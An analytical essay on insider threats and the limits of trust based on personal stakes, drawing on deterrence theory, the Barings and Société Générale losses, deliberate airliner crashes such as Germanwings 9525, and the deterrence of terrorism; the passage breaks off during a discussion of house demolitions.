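# Insider Catastrophes and the Limits of Trusting People Who Have Something to Lose

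## What it means to trust someone because they have something to lose

Stakes-based trust means relying on someone because they would also lose something by harming others. Trusting an airline pilot you have never met seems reasonable partly because the pilot is on board too. A bank has a similar reason to trust a trader with its money, since a trader who ruins the bank will lose his career and may well go to prison. These stakes did not prevent the crash of Germanwings flight 9525 in 2015, the collapse of the British bank Barings in 1995, or the loss of several billion euros at the French bank Société Générale in 2008.

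Organisations place this kind of trust in insiders. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), applies the word to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. *Insider*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, includes a definition that uses "entity" instead of "person", so it covers software, and that makes misuse of the access part of the meaning. The most useful definition combines elements of both and treats an *insider* as a person or system with authorised access who can cause harm by misusing it. By that definition, every airline pilot is an insider, including the great majority who will never harm anyone, and so is an AI agent with standing permission to alter a company's files. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities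 on Radar*, a security practitioner already discusses such agents in these terms and warns that they can do damage without any human intending it.

A *stake* is something an agent stands to lose if things go wrong, such as life, liberty, income or reputation. *Shared fate* is the special case in which the insider suffers the same physical harm as the people who depend on him, as a pilot does when a plane crashes with passengers aboard. A trader also has something to lose if his bank fails, but he does not share the creditors' fate in this sense, because his loss is different from theirs and usually much smaller.

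Passengers trust a pilot for reasons besides his wish to live. They count on his competence, because a pilot who badly wants to survive may still be unable to land in a crosswind. They count on his character, because a decent pilot would not kill them even if he could parachute out first. They also count on outside checks, such as a second pilot or a medical examination. Checks are easy to confuse with stakes because many of them work partly through stakes. An auditor who may discover a fraud, for example, gives a trader a reason not to attempt it. The prospect of an audit will not stop a trader who does not care about getting caught, but a trading limit enforced by software still will.

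### Trust, reliance and self-interest

Among philosophers, Russell Hardin comes closest to treating stakes as the basis of trust. In a passage from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), reproduced by the archival research project InterPARES Trust, he describes trust as "encapsulated interest". One person trusts another because the other wants their relationship to continue and so has an interest in taking the first person's interests seriously. A supplier who wants next year's order, for example, has a reason to care whether this year's customer is satisfied. *Trust, Distrust, and Power* reports that Hardin denies trust is involved when one person holds a gun to another's head, even though the gunman knows exactly what the other's interest is. Stakes-based trust is therefore wider than Hardin's notion. A trader who hopes for a long career at the bank fits encapsulated interest fairly well.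 A pilot's wish to survive fits it badly. He shares an interest with his passengers for as long as he wants to land, but that interest has nothing to do with any relationship to them, and he will never meet most of them.

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argues that to trust someone is to rely on their good will, so she would not call most of this trust. People also rely on one another's fear, habits or greed, and can do so while believing the other bears them ill will. In her example, customers in a shop where someone has poisoned the food may no longer trust their fellow shoppers, but may still rely on those shoppers' fear of the new security guards. Kant's neighbours, who set their day by his regular walk, relied only on his habits. If he had slept in, he would have disappointed them without letting them down. Trust, by contrast, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and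 not just disappointed". Later writers tend to leave out being let down and speak only of betrayal, as *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out. Baier includes pilots among the people to whom we hand over our bodily safety with hardly a thought. On her account, passengers who counted only on the pilot's wish to live would be relying on him without trusting him.

Both accounts have problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* discusses a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. He is predictable, but few people would call him trustworthy. To challenge Hardin's account, the entry then changes the case so that the employer treats the women decently on the surface because he wants to keep them around for unsavoury reasons of his own. He now has an interest in the relationship continuing, but he still seems unworthy of trust.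 Baier's account has the opposite weakness, because people often trust strangers to behave decently without supposing that the strangers wish them well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* sets out Katherine Hawley's view, which drops the question of motive and asks whether the other person has made a commitment. This view seems to fit pilots and traders best. They take on a duty when they take the job, and someone who abuses the position betrays the people who depended on him, whatever those people were counting on.

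The dispute is partly about a word, and "stakes-based trust" can keep its name without settling it. But Baier's distinction matters in practice, because when an insider has both good will and self-interest as reasons to behave well, nobody can tell from the good behaviour which one is responsible. Inspection also affects the two differently. Baier calls trust a fragile plant that may not survive a look at its roots, and a manager who secretly follows an employee home to check on him has arguably stopped trusting him. Reliance on stakes usually requires inspection, since a penalty deters only if misconduct might be detected. Shared fate is the exception, because a pilot who flies into the ground suffers the consequences whether or not anyone is watching, and this is a good part of its appeal as a safeguard.

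### The deterrence condition

*Deterrence* means preventing an act through the expected cost to the one who would commit it. The standard economic treatment is by Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker was asking how much a society should spend on enforcement, and for that he needed a theory of when people offend. He assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected utility exceeds what he could get by putting his time and resources to other uses. Let Y be the offender's income from the offence, counting psychological rewards as well as money, f the money equivalent of the punishment, p the probability of conviction, and U the person's utility function. Then the expected utility of offending is

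EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For someone who is neutral about risk, so that utility simply tracks money, this reduces to Y − p × f. If the best alternative is worth A, the person offends when Y − p × f is greater than A, or equivalently when Y − A is greater than p × f. Now write g for Y − A, the expected gain over behaving well, and replace the court's punishment with v(S), the value the agent puts on whatever is at stake, S. The stake deters the act when

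p × v(S) > g

where p is the chance of losing S as the agent perceives it.

Suppose a trader is considering an unauthorised position that he expects to add £300,000 to his pay. He values his job, reputation and freedom at £2 million in all, and he puts the chance of losing them at 20 per cent. His expected loss is 0.2 × £2 million, or £400,000. This is more than the £300,000 he expects to gain, so he does not take the position. He would take it if he thought the chance of losing them was below 15 per cent.

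The condition depends entirely on the agent's own estimates, so an employer who thinks an employee has a lot to lose may be wrong about how the employee sees it. It also leaves out harm to other people. A trader with a conscience will count that harm as a loss to himself, but then trusting him means relying partly on his character.

Becker's analysis gives some reason to expect good behaviour from people in good jobs. The same prison sentence costs more in lost income to someone who could earn more outside, so a well-paid pilot or trader should be easier to deter than most. Becker also asked whether the likelihood of punishment (p) or its severity (f) matters more. For a risk-neutral person, a 10 per cent rise in p deters as much as a 10 per cent rise in f. A person who likes risk responds more to p, and a person who dislikes it responds more to f. Becker cites early studies of seven felonies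 across US states, which found that both discouraged crime and that p usually had the larger effect. He inferred that offenders tend to like risk, at least over the range of punishments in use. It is unclear how far this applies to bank employees.

The theory does not explain v(S). Becker thought that a useful account of crime could dispense with "psychological inadequacies" and treat offenders as people with ordinary motives who face different costs and benefits. One can describe a suicidal pilot in this framework by assigning a strange value to his own life, but the framework does not explain how he came to value his life that way or how anyone might have noticed.

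The condition can break down in four ways, and the trader's figures show each of them.

A trusted person may stop caring about what he stands to lose. If v(S), the value he places on it, falls to zero, so does his expected loss, and hiring more auditors will not raise it. For someone who wants to die, the value of staying alive is negative, and the near-certainty of death becomes part of the attraction. Shared fate is especially vulnerable to this failure. A crash kills the pilot whether or not anyone finds out why, so p, the probability of the loss, is close to 1, and deterrence depends entirely on v(S).

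The possible loss may also be capped far below the harm. The trader has £2 million to lose whether the bank loses £2 million or £2 billion, but his potential gain may grow with the damage he can do. Suppose a position five times the size would bring him £1.5 million. His expected loss is still £400,000, and he would have to put the chance of losing his stake above 75 per cent before it stopped him.

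Detection may also seem unlikely. A trader who knows which reports nobody reads might put p at one in twenty, which brings the expected cost down to £100,000. Insiders are well placed to make this judgement, but they can get it wrong. An overconfident trader will go ahead even when a control is going to catch him, and the bank can then punish him but still bears the loss.

Finally, the person may already have done enough to lose the stake. Say the trader took the position, lost money and hid the loss. If he confesses, he loses his £2 million for certain. If he carries on, with what he judges a 90 per cent chance of exposure, he expects to lose £1.8 million. Carrying on saves him an expected £200,000, so the stake now gives him a reason to continue. The bank needs *marginal deterrence*, an extra penalty for doing more harm, to give him a reason to stop, but here there is none.

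A man who no longer values his stake and a man who has already forfeited it can look much the same from the outside, because both keep doing damage that will ruin them. Yet their states of mind may be nearly opposite. The trader with the hidden loss has already forfeited his stake, but he may be carrying on because he cares a great deal about his career.

### Three insiders

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 waited until he was alone in the cockpit, then set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. He had both his life and his career to lose. The *Final Report* (2016) by BEA, the French air accident investigator, says he probably feared losing his right to fly. He had no specific insurance for the lost income.

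Barings collapsed on 26 February 1995 under losses that Nick Leeson, its head trader in Singapore, had been hiding almost since his arrival in 1992. The cumulative loss was £827 million, according to the official statement in Hansard (1995), the record of the British Parliament. Leeson stood to lose his job, his liberty and a bonus for 1994 that The Independent put at £450,000.

In January 2008 Société Générale discovered fictitious and unauthorised trades by Jérôme Kerviel, an equity derivatives trader. The bank lost €4.9 billion, according to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*. Kerviel stood to lose his job and his liberty. Société Générale recorded that magistrates opened criminal proceedings on 28 January. International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth* reports that his bonus for 2007 was €300,000, half of what he had asked for.

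Both banking cases show the cap on personal loss. Barings lost about 1,800 times Leeson's bonus, and Société Générale about 16,000 times Kerviel's. Freedom is worth more than a bonus, but hardly enough to close gaps of that size. Barings also shows how much damage can occur after a person has nothing left to lose. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) notes that the true loss at the end of 1994, against group capital of about £350 million, might not have brought the bank down. The losses that did came in the last two months, when Leeson could already expect ruin if anyone discovered the account.

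The cases do not clearly support the hypothesis that all three men were indifferent to what they stood to lose. Leeson spent more than two years concealing his trading losses, which suggests he had something he wanted to keep. The co-pilot, if the investigators are right, feared losing his licence at a time when he was prepared to give up his life. A person may therefore be indifferent to losing one thing and still fear losing another.

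There are four competing explanations for why the stakes failed. The most reassuring is that stakes do work, and these disasters are rare exceptions among a vast number of uneventful flights and trades. The second is that no stake can restrain a person who no longer values it, however large it looks to others. The third is that the stakes themselves were to blame, because fear of losing a licence, a job or a bonus led these insiders to hide trouble they might otherwise have reported. The last is that personal stakes were never the real safeguard, and the disasters happened because the organisations lacked adequate checks on the people they relied on.

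## The view that stakes work and these cases are rare exceptions

Thomas Hobbes made the classic case for relying on fear. In *Leviathan* (1651), he listed the passions that incline people with no common ruler to stop fighting one another. He put "fear of death" first, ahead of the desire for a comfortable life and the hope of earning one. He thought anyone who needs strangers to keep their word should rely on fear, because generosity is too rare to count on. But he admitted that the fear of death has limits, since most men would rather risk their lives than leave an insult unavenged.

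Shared fate relies on this passion without needing a ruler, and the airline safety record seems to support it strongly. Airways reports that the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counted 38.7 million flights and eight fatal accidents in 2025. Nearly all of those flights had two pilots who could have destroyed the aircraft.

Defenders of stakes can add that deterred acts leave no record. If a pilot or a trader briefly considers doing something terrible but decides against it because of what he would lose, no investigator writes a report. The known cases are all failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often stakes work.

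The missing record is a problem for the defenders too, because flights would also be uneventful if pilots simply had no wish to kill anyone. Insurance Journal (2022) reports surveys in which about 4 to 8 per cent of airline pilots had contemplated suicide, roughly the same rate as in the general population. Contemplating suicide is a long way from attempting it, but some of these pilots must have had a weak wish to live for a time, and almost none of them crashed an airliner. Their consciences, their families and the colleague in the next seat were presumably much of the reason. The airline record is therefore good evidence that pilots deserve trust, but weaker evidence that shared fate is the reason. To isolate the effect of a stake, criminologists have looked for situations where the stake changes and the people stay much the same.

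### Certainty and severity of punishment

Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University who has reviewed the research several times, concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the evidence for a deterrent effect is far more consistent for the certainty of punishment than for its severity. The chance of getting caught is the most important part of that certainty. Lengthening an already long sentence seems to add little deterrence.

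Some of the best evidence on the severity of punishment comes from David Lee and Justin McCrary, who followed young offenders in Florida past the age of 18, when adult courts take over from juvenile ones and the expected punishment jumps. Offending fell by only about 2 per cent. One likely reason is that impatient people give little weight to extra time at the end of a sentence. Severity does have some effect when the jump is large enough. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok estimated that California's three-strikes law, under which a third felony could mean 25 years to life, cut felony arrests by 17 to 20 per cent among people who already had two strikes.

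The findings on certainty come largely from policing. When police forces concentrate officers on a few high-crime street corners, crime there usually falls. Nagin thinks this works mainly because an officer standing outside a shop makes robbing it look hopeless, so nobody tries and no arrest is needed. *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), a review by the economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary, found that crime responds to police numbers and the availability of decent legal work, but the evidence for harsher sentences was weaker. In an experiment reported in *Reducing Crime Through Environmental Design* (2022), Chalfin and other colleagues put temporary lighting towers at randomly chosen public housing developments in New York. Serious outdoor crime at night fell by about 36 per cent, with no change in penalties. The light probably made offenders expect to be seen, although it may also have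 helped residents protect themselves.

Almost all of this research concerns street crime, and it may not carry over to a cockpit or a trading floor. If it does, shared fate should be the stronger deterrent, because the loss is immediate and nearly certain. A trader's prison sentence is uncertain and may be years away, so a bank is likely to deter him more by finding hidden positions quickly than by threatening him with a longer sentence.

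### Deliberate and suspected airliner crashes

BEA, which investigated the Germanwings crash, compiled a list of cases, which is needed to estimate a base rate. It searched its own database and that of the UN's civil aviation agency for events since 1980 in which a crew member intentionally manoeuvred to destroy the aircraft, in which investigators could not rule this out, or in which a mental disorder affected the safety of the flight. Excluding terrorism, it found 12 events, seven of them fatal.

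Two of the seven do not belong in a count of airliner crashes. One was a cargo flight in Alaska whose captain had taken cocaine, and nothing in BEA's summary suggests that he meant to crash. In the other, a pilot who had lost his licence on medical grounds flew an empty Air Botswana aircraft into the ground at Gaborone airport, killing only himself. To the remaining five, the table adds Germanwings, Malaysia Airlines flight 370 (which BEA's list omits) and two later crashes.

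| Flight | Year | Deaths | What investigators have established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Airlines DC-8 | 1982 | 24 | The captain pushed the nose down on final approach; he had schizophrenia |
| Royal Air Maroc ATR 42 | 1994 | 44 | The captain deliberately flew into the ground |
| SilkAir 185 | 1997 | 104 | No technical explanation found; cause undetermined |
| EgyptAir 990 | 1999 | 217 | The relief co-pilot's inputs caused the crash; his reason is unknown |
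| LAM Mozambique 470 | 2013 | 33 | The captain, alone in the cockpit, set a descent into the ground |
| Malaysia Airlines 370 | 2014 | 239 | Someone probably diverted the aircraft on purpose; who and why are unknown |
| Germanwings 9525 | 2015 | 150 | The co-pilot deliberately flew into the ground |
| China Eastern 5735 | 2022 | 132 | Both fuel switches moved to cutoff in cruise; no official cause |
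| Air India 171 | 2025 | 260 | Both fuel switches moved to cutoff after take-off; no final report as of late November 2026 |

Newspapers often treat all nine as pilot suicides, but investigators have established much less than that in five of them.

SilkAir 185 was cruising over Indonesia at 35,000 feet when its two flight recorders stopped, one after the other. The aircraft then dived into a river without a distress call. Indonesia's investigators, who led the inquiry, did not determine the cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which took part, disagreed in written comments in 2000, arguing that intentional action by a pilot, more likely the captain, could explain the crash.

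The recorders from EgyptAir 990 show what happened more clearly than why. The relief co-pilot was alone when the autopilot disengaged and the nose went down, and by BEA's account he kept commanding a descent after the captain came back and asked him to help pull up. AirlineRatings' *Pilot Suicides* quotes the NTSB's conclusion, which attributes the crash to his control inputs but says the reason for them "was not determined". Egypt's authorities strongly rejected any suggestion of a deliberate act. The Bloomberg article in Insurance Journal says investigators found the crash to be intentional, which goes further than the NTSB did.

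Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared over the Indian Ocean. According to the same article, the Malaysian inquiry concluded that someone had probably flown it there on purpose. A pilot is an obvious suspect, but the inquiry did not say who was responsible or why they did it.

The evidence on China Eastern 5735 became much stronger in 2026, when the NTSB, which had helped recover data from the damaged recorders, released its recorder report in response to a freedom of information request. The Chinese authorities have never published a final report, and in May 2025 they refused a citizen's request for a progress report, citing "national security and social stability". According to Fear of Landing's *Fuel Switches in the Cutoff Position on China Eastern flight 5735*, the fuel switches on both engines moved from run to cutoff at 29,000 feet, and the engines then slowed. The generators then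 dropped offline and the flight data recorder lost power as the aircraft descended through about 26,000 feet. The plotted data also show both control columns moving forward, although the NTSB's text does not mention this.

*NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash*, by Chen and Broderick, reports that the NTSB found no technical fault that would explain the crash, but the NTSB gave no probable cause. Neil Campbell, a former Australian air safety investigator, told Insurance Journal (2026) that the switch movements looked like a "deliberate event". His is an outsider's opinion, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for turning off both engines in cruise.

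Air India 171 also lost fuel to both engines, seconds after leaving Ahmedabad for London. Ryan (2026), in *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed*, summarises the preliminary report by India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau. The two fuel switches moved to cutoff about a second apart. One pilot asked the other about it, and the other said he had not done it. The switches then moved back to run, and one engine had begun to recover when the recording ended. The bureau also mentioned a 2018 US advisory bulletin about switches of this kind whose locking feature might disengage. Air India had not carried out the suggested inspections, because they were not compulsory.

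In July 2026 an Indian minister told parliament that Boeing had examined a fuel switch and its locking mechanism and found nothing abnormal. Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026) applies this finding to the aircraft that crashed. The New Indian Express's *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026) quotes the minister's written reply and links the test to a different Air India flight, whose pilot had reported a faulty switch that February. The second account is more detailed and seems more likely to be right. If so, the test offers only indirect evidence about the switches on flight 171.

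Other officials have gone further than the bureau. The German news site aero.de reports in *Indien* (2026) that in July 2025 the head of the US aviation regulator expressed great confidence that the fuel control unit had no mechanical problem, and also ruled out accidental movement of the switches. Press reports based on unnamed sources describe investigators as leaning towards deliberate action, but the bureau has published no such finding. A court filing in July 2026 disclosed that the bureau had conducted a psychological autopsy, a reconstruction of a dead person's state of mind. CNA's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026) notes that the filing did not identify whose. Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026) reports that on 18 November the government's lawyer told India's Supreme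 Court the investigation was nearly complete. James (2026) reported in *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told* that the final report needed another two to three weeks. Until it is published, flight 171 can be counted only as an open case.

### The base rate

No single source counts all airline flights since 1980, but two overlapping counts together cover the period. Boeing counted 686 million departures by Western-built jets from 1959 to 2014, a figure the Flight Safety Foundation reproduces. This count excludes turboprops, so the Royal Air Maroc crash has to be left out of the comparison. It also includes two decades of flights before the period BEA searched, which makes the crashes look somewhat rarer than they were.

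The other count comes from IATA, which estimated that airlines made 601 million flights from the start of 2004 to June 2022, according to Intersec's *Pilot Mass-Murder Suicides*. Airways gives 76.6 million for 2024 and 2025 together. If airlines made about 50 million flights in the eighteen months between those periods, a little below the 2024–2025 rate, the total from 2004 to 2025 is about 728 million.

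| Flights | Crashes included | One crash per |
|---|---|---|
| 686 million, 1959–2014 | Japan Airlines, LAM 470 | 343 million flights |
| 686 million, 1959–2014 | The same, plus EgyptAir 990 | 229 million flights |
| 686 million, 1959–2014 | The same three, plus SilkAir 185 and Malaysia Airlines 370 | 137 million flights |
| 728 million, 2004–2025 | LAM 470, Germanwings 9525 | 364 million flights |
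| 728 million, 2004–2025 | The same, plus China Eastern 5735 | 243 million flights |
| 728 million, 2004–2025 | The same three, plus Malaysia Airlines 370 and Air India 171 | 146 million flights |

Including the disputed cases changes the rate of deliberate crashes by a factor of about two and a half, but the rate is tiny either way. For comparison, IATA (2026) puts the rate of fatal accidents in 2021–2025 at one per 5.6 million flights, about 26 times the highest recent figure for deliberate crashes.

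Chance adds more uncertainty to these estimates than the disputes do. With two events in 728 million flights, a standard 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate runs from about one in 3 billion to one in 100 million. With five events, it runs from about one in 450 million to one in 62 million. One more crash would noticeably change any of these estimates.

A rate per flight also makes insiders look safer, because it spreads one pilot's act over all pilots' flights. Suppose a pilot makes 15,000 flights in a career, with two pilots on each. The recent figures then imply that between one pilot in 50,000 and one in 20,000 will deliberately crash an airliner at some point. For an airline that employed 5,000 pilots for full careers, the chance that one of them would do so is between about one in ten and one in five. This calculation treats all pilots and airlines as alike, which they surely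 are not, but it suggests why a risk that a passenger can sensibly ignore may still deserve an airline's attention.

### A larger share of fewer deaths

The main objection to the reassuring view is that, as engineers and trainers eliminate other causes of death in aviation, deliberate crashes make up a larger share of the deaths that remain. According to the Bloomberg figures in Insurance Journal, deaths on Western-built jets fell from 5,005 in 2001–2010 to 1,858 in the following decade, while deaths from suspected pilot suicides rose. From 2012 to 2021, pilot error, mechanical failure and other causes killed 1,745 people. The three crashes that Bloomberg counted as intentional killed 422, or about 19 per cent of the combined total. If Malaysia Airlines 370 is counted among the other causes instead, the share falls to about 8 per cent.

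More recent shares depend even more on open cases. AirlineRatings' *800 Lives Lost* puts deaths in commercial airline crashes between 2014 and 2025 at more than 2,500, of which about 800, nearly a third, would be due to pilot suicide if the Air India inquiry confirmed that cause. The figure of 800 also assumes suicide in the Malaysian and Chinese cases. If only Germanwings is counted, the share is about 6 per cent. In 2025, 241 of the 394 people who died aboard airliners were on Air India 171, so whether most of that year's deaths are attributed to deliberate acts, or possibly none, depends on how that one crash is classified. *PREVENTing Pilot murder-suicide*, a policy review from Beihang University and Delft University of Technology, calls the problem "critical and under-addressed" and cites the preliminary discussion of Air India 171 among its examples.

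Counting expected deaths answers the second part of the objection, that frequency is the wrong measure when one act kills everyone aboard. The two established crashes since 2004 killed 183 people, or about 0.25 per million flights. All five killed 814, or about 1.1 per million. Over 22 years, that averages 8 to 37 deaths a year. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) gives an average of 173 deaths a year aboard airliners from all accidents in 2020–2024, so on the higher count, deliberate crashes are a substantial part of the remaining danger in flying.

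But the total risk is small, even if deliberate crashes make up a large share of it. On the highest recent estimate, someone who takes ten flights a year for sixty years has about a 1 in 240,000 chance of dying in a deliberate crash. The share would rise as other causes of crashes declined, even if pilots became no more dangerous, and the two halves of the base-rate table show no sign that deliberate crashes have become more frequent per flight. A passenger deciding whether to board should look at the absolute risk. On that measure, those who argue that stakes work are right, and people who reacted to Germanwings by saying they would never fly again were mistaken.

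The share matters more to someone deciding what to fix next. Decades of work on engines, training and navigation have made other accidents much rarer, while the rate of deliberate crashes seems to have stayed about the same. This is to be expected if shared fate already deters everyone it can. A pilot cannot become more certain to die in his own crash, so any further improvement has to come from something else. That will be difficult to find, because the review of past cases described in *No Clear Pattern* (Werfelman, 2016) found no pattern of motives that would identify such pilots in advance.

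The view that stakes work is also much harder to support in banking. Nobody knows how many traders have had the opportunity to hide a large loss, so nobody can say what fraction did what Leeson and Kerviel did. The number of known cases is unreliable too, because a trader who hides a loss and then wins the money back may never be discovered, whereas people always notice when an airliner fails to arrive. The small number of famous rogue traders could mean that stakes deter nearly everyone, or that banks mainly discover the ones who keep losing.

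## The view that stakes cannot hold someone who no longer values them

Fear of death may restrain almost every pilot, but it cannot restrain one who does not fear death. The Roman philosopher Seneca made this point in his fourth letter to his friend Lucilius, writing that "he is lord of your life that scorns his own" (*Seneca's Moral Epistles 1-65*, translated by Richard Gummere). The letter is about how to stop being afraid of dying. Seneca argued that Lucilius had no reason to fear powerful men in particular, since a highwayman or a slave could kill him just as easily. But his examples also include insiders. He thought angry slaves had killed as many people as angry kings had, and he reminded Lucilius of those who had died through plots in their own homes.

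The same letter mentions people who gave up their lives for what Seneca considered trifling reasons. One wanted to escape a bad-tempered master's taunts, and another had run away and did not want to be caught. They were still afraid, but they feared something else more than death.

Machiavelli drew a similar conclusion in *The Prince* from the murder of the Roman emperor Caracalla by a centurion in his bodyguard. Princes cannot avoid such deaths, he wrote in chapter 19, "because any one who does not fear to die can inflict them" (W. K. Marriott's 1908 translation). Elsewhere in the chapter he is fairly optimistic about deterrence, because an ordinary conspirator fears punishment and needs accomplices, any of whom could profit by denouncing him. A man who is ready to die does not fear punishment, and if he already stands next to the emperor he may not need accomplices either. Machiavelli told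 princes to worry less about such men because they are very rare, and to avoid gravely injuring anyone in their service. He did not suggest harsher penalties. Caracalla had killed the centurion's brother and threatened the centurion daily, but still kept him in the bodyguard.

Unlike Seneca's angry slaves and Machiavelli's centurion, who had a grievance against their victims, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 had nothing against his passengers, as far as anyone knows.

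### The co-pilot's illness

The co-pilot was 27. BEA reconstructed his medical history from files that German investigators had obtained. He became severely depressed in August 2008, just before he started flight training, and broke it off that November. He had thoughts of suicide and made several agreements with his psychiatrist not to act on them. He was treated with medication and psychotherapy, and in July 2009 the psychiatrist reported that he had fully recovered. Lufthansa's medical centre had declined to renew his medical certificate in April and again in mid-July. At the end of July it issued a new one that would become invalid if the depression returned. The US regulator gave him a certificate with a similar condition in 2010. Lufthansa's doctors knew his history and renewed the German certificate regularly until July 2014, seeing no sign of a relapse.

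In December 2014 he began to complain about his sight and his sleep. Several eye specialists found nothing physically wrong. In February 2015 a doctor diagnosed an anxiety disorder and a psychosomatic disorder, and a psychiatrist prescribed an antidepressant. On 10 March the same doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended psychiatric treatment in hospital. Two days later the doctor signed him off work for 19 days, but the airline never received the certificate. It was still in force on 24 March, when he deliberately flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing himself and the other 149 people aboard.

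Nobody knows for certain what illness he had. BEA concluded that he had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, but its account of his medical history, which it amended in June 2025, is more cautious. His relatives and doctors exercised their right to refuse interviews, and the records alone were not enough for an unambiguous diagnosis. Most of the experts BEA consulted thought the records might fit a psychotic depressive episode that lasted from December until the crash, but they could not exclude other illnesses and thought a personality disorder was also possible.

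Depression alone would explain little. BEA cites studies in which about 10 per cent of people reported having had a period of depression at some point in their lives, and depression very rarely leads to violence against others. It is also treatable, and people with suicidal thoughts can get help from a doctor or a crisis line.

### A nearly clean test of the deterrence condition

When a stake fails to deter someone, an outsider usually can't tell which part of the deterrence condition, p × v(S) > g, was responsible. The person may have thought they were unlikely to lose the stake, expected a large gain, or decided the stake wasn't worth keeping.

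The Germanwings case removes most of this uncertainty. Death was certain, so p was 1 and the condition reduces to v(S) > g. The stake did not deter the co-pilot, so he must have valued staying alive no more than whatever he expected to gain. Nothing in BEA's account suggests that he expected money or was serving a cause, so g was probably small and v(S) must have been small or negative. One could count death itself as the gain, but that only describes the same state of mind in different words. The airline could not have solved the problem by raising the stake, because his life was already part of it.

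The test is imperfect because p is the chance of loss as the agent perceives it. Someone who has lost contact with reality might not believe he will die, or might have a strange idea of what dying involves. But the BEA thought some of the co-pilot's actions on that morning's outbound flight might have been a rehearsal for suicide. If they were, he probably understood what would happen to him.

A low v(S) also fails to explain why he killed the other 149 people on board. It explains why the fear of death did not stop him, but their lives should have been reason enough to land. Nearly all suicidal people harm nobody else. Either his conscience failed as well, or he had become unable to think about his passengers properly, and the theory of stakes does not settle which.

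### Whether "indifference" is the right word

BEA gives some reason to suspect that the co-pilot had become unable to think about what he stood to lose. It cites the American suicide researcher Edwin Shneidman, who wrote in 1985 that the common state of mind in suicide is constriction, a narrowing of thought like tunnel vision. For a time the person cannot or will not try to solve the problem that troubles him, and may see only all-or-nothing choices. Shneidman thought that people with high standards were especially vulnerable when something suddenly blocked their progress. BEA suggests that constriction may be why the co-pilot did not respond to air traffic controllers or to people knocking on the cockpit door. It adds that another person's presence might help to break this state, which would be surprising if the co-pilot had calmly decided to die.

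BEA uses the loss of contact with reality to answer a different question, why he told neither the airline nor an aviation doctor that he was ill. It thinks this loss was probable and that it impaired his judgement. But it also concludes that he knew he was unfit to fly, since he kept consulting doctors and wrote to his psychiatrist about extra medication he had taken. Both may be true, because a person can know he is ill and still judge very badly what to do about it.

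The co-pilot was more likely in distress than indifferent. An indifferent man would hardly have gone from one eye specialist to the next or looked into insuring his future income. The co-pilot had apparently done the latter by December, when he wrote that the condition on his medical certificate was making it hard to get a policy. Seneca was recommending something closer to real indifference, a calm readiness to die that people reach through daily reflection. The value the co-pilot put on his life may have changed from week to week. He had flown on more than thirty days since the start of December, and until 24 March he had landed safely every time.

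The prospect of dying will not deter a pilot who scorns death or one who is too ill to want to live. The difference between them matters a great deal for prevention, though, because an illness can lower v(S) within weeks and treatment can raise it again. An airline that thinks only about what its pilots stand to lose will overlook this, since a pilot's stake looks the same on paper whether or not he wants to live.

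### Threatening what outlasts the attacker

A defender of deterrence might reply that people who accept death still care about other things. The threat of prison won't deter someone who expects to die that day, but he may care what happens afterwards to his family or to a cause he believes in.

The little research on this possibility mostly concerns terrorism. NSI (2024), a US consultancy, dates the field to just over two decades ago. The political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva made an early contribution with *Deterring Terrorism* (2005), when official US strategy held that traditional deterrence would not work against terrorists. They define a terrorist's motivation as how much he values his political goals above everything else, including his life, liberty and property. A highly motivated terrorist therefore has a great deal to lose if his cause suffers, and a state can threaten that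 cause. The state must also offer to leave some part of the cause alone if the group holds back, since a group that expects the worst whatever it does has no reason to cooperate. This works only if both sides prefer some outcome to all-out conflict.

Trager and Zagorcheva also point out that the person who carries out an attack depends on others, such as financiers, who may be much less willing to suffer for it. A smaller threat can also be enough early in the preparations, when success is still uncertain. Suppose a supporter values a successful attack at 100 and counts a prison sentence as a loss of 50. Just before the attack, with a 90 per cent chance of success, he expects a benefit of 90, so even certain imprisonment would not deter him. When planning begins, with a 10 per cent chance of success, he expects a benefit of only 10, so a 25 per cent chance of prison, an expected loss of 12.5,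 is enough to keep him out.

Trager and Zagorcheva's main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, an armed group in the southern Philippines. The US and Philippine governments accommodated some of its political goals and warned that it could lose this accommodation if it cooperated with al-Qaida. Trager and Zagorcheva regard this as the best available way to keep groups like the Front and al-Qaida apart. Their reading of this one case is plausible, but the Front was unusually easy to deter in this way because it had local ambitions that a government could partly satisfy.

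### House demolitions and suicide attacks

The question of families has better data. During the second Palestinian uprising the Israeli army demolished or sealed the homes of suicide attackers and of other people it held responsible for violence. One aim was to deter potential attackers who cared about their relatives' future. Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, tested whether it worked, using records of 628 punitive demolitions and 150 Palestinian suicide attackers between 2000 and 2005. They counted the attackers who came from each of 16 districts in each month and related that number to demolitions in the same district the month before. In simplified form, their model is

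expected attackers = exp(β × demolitions last month + other factors + district effect + year effect)

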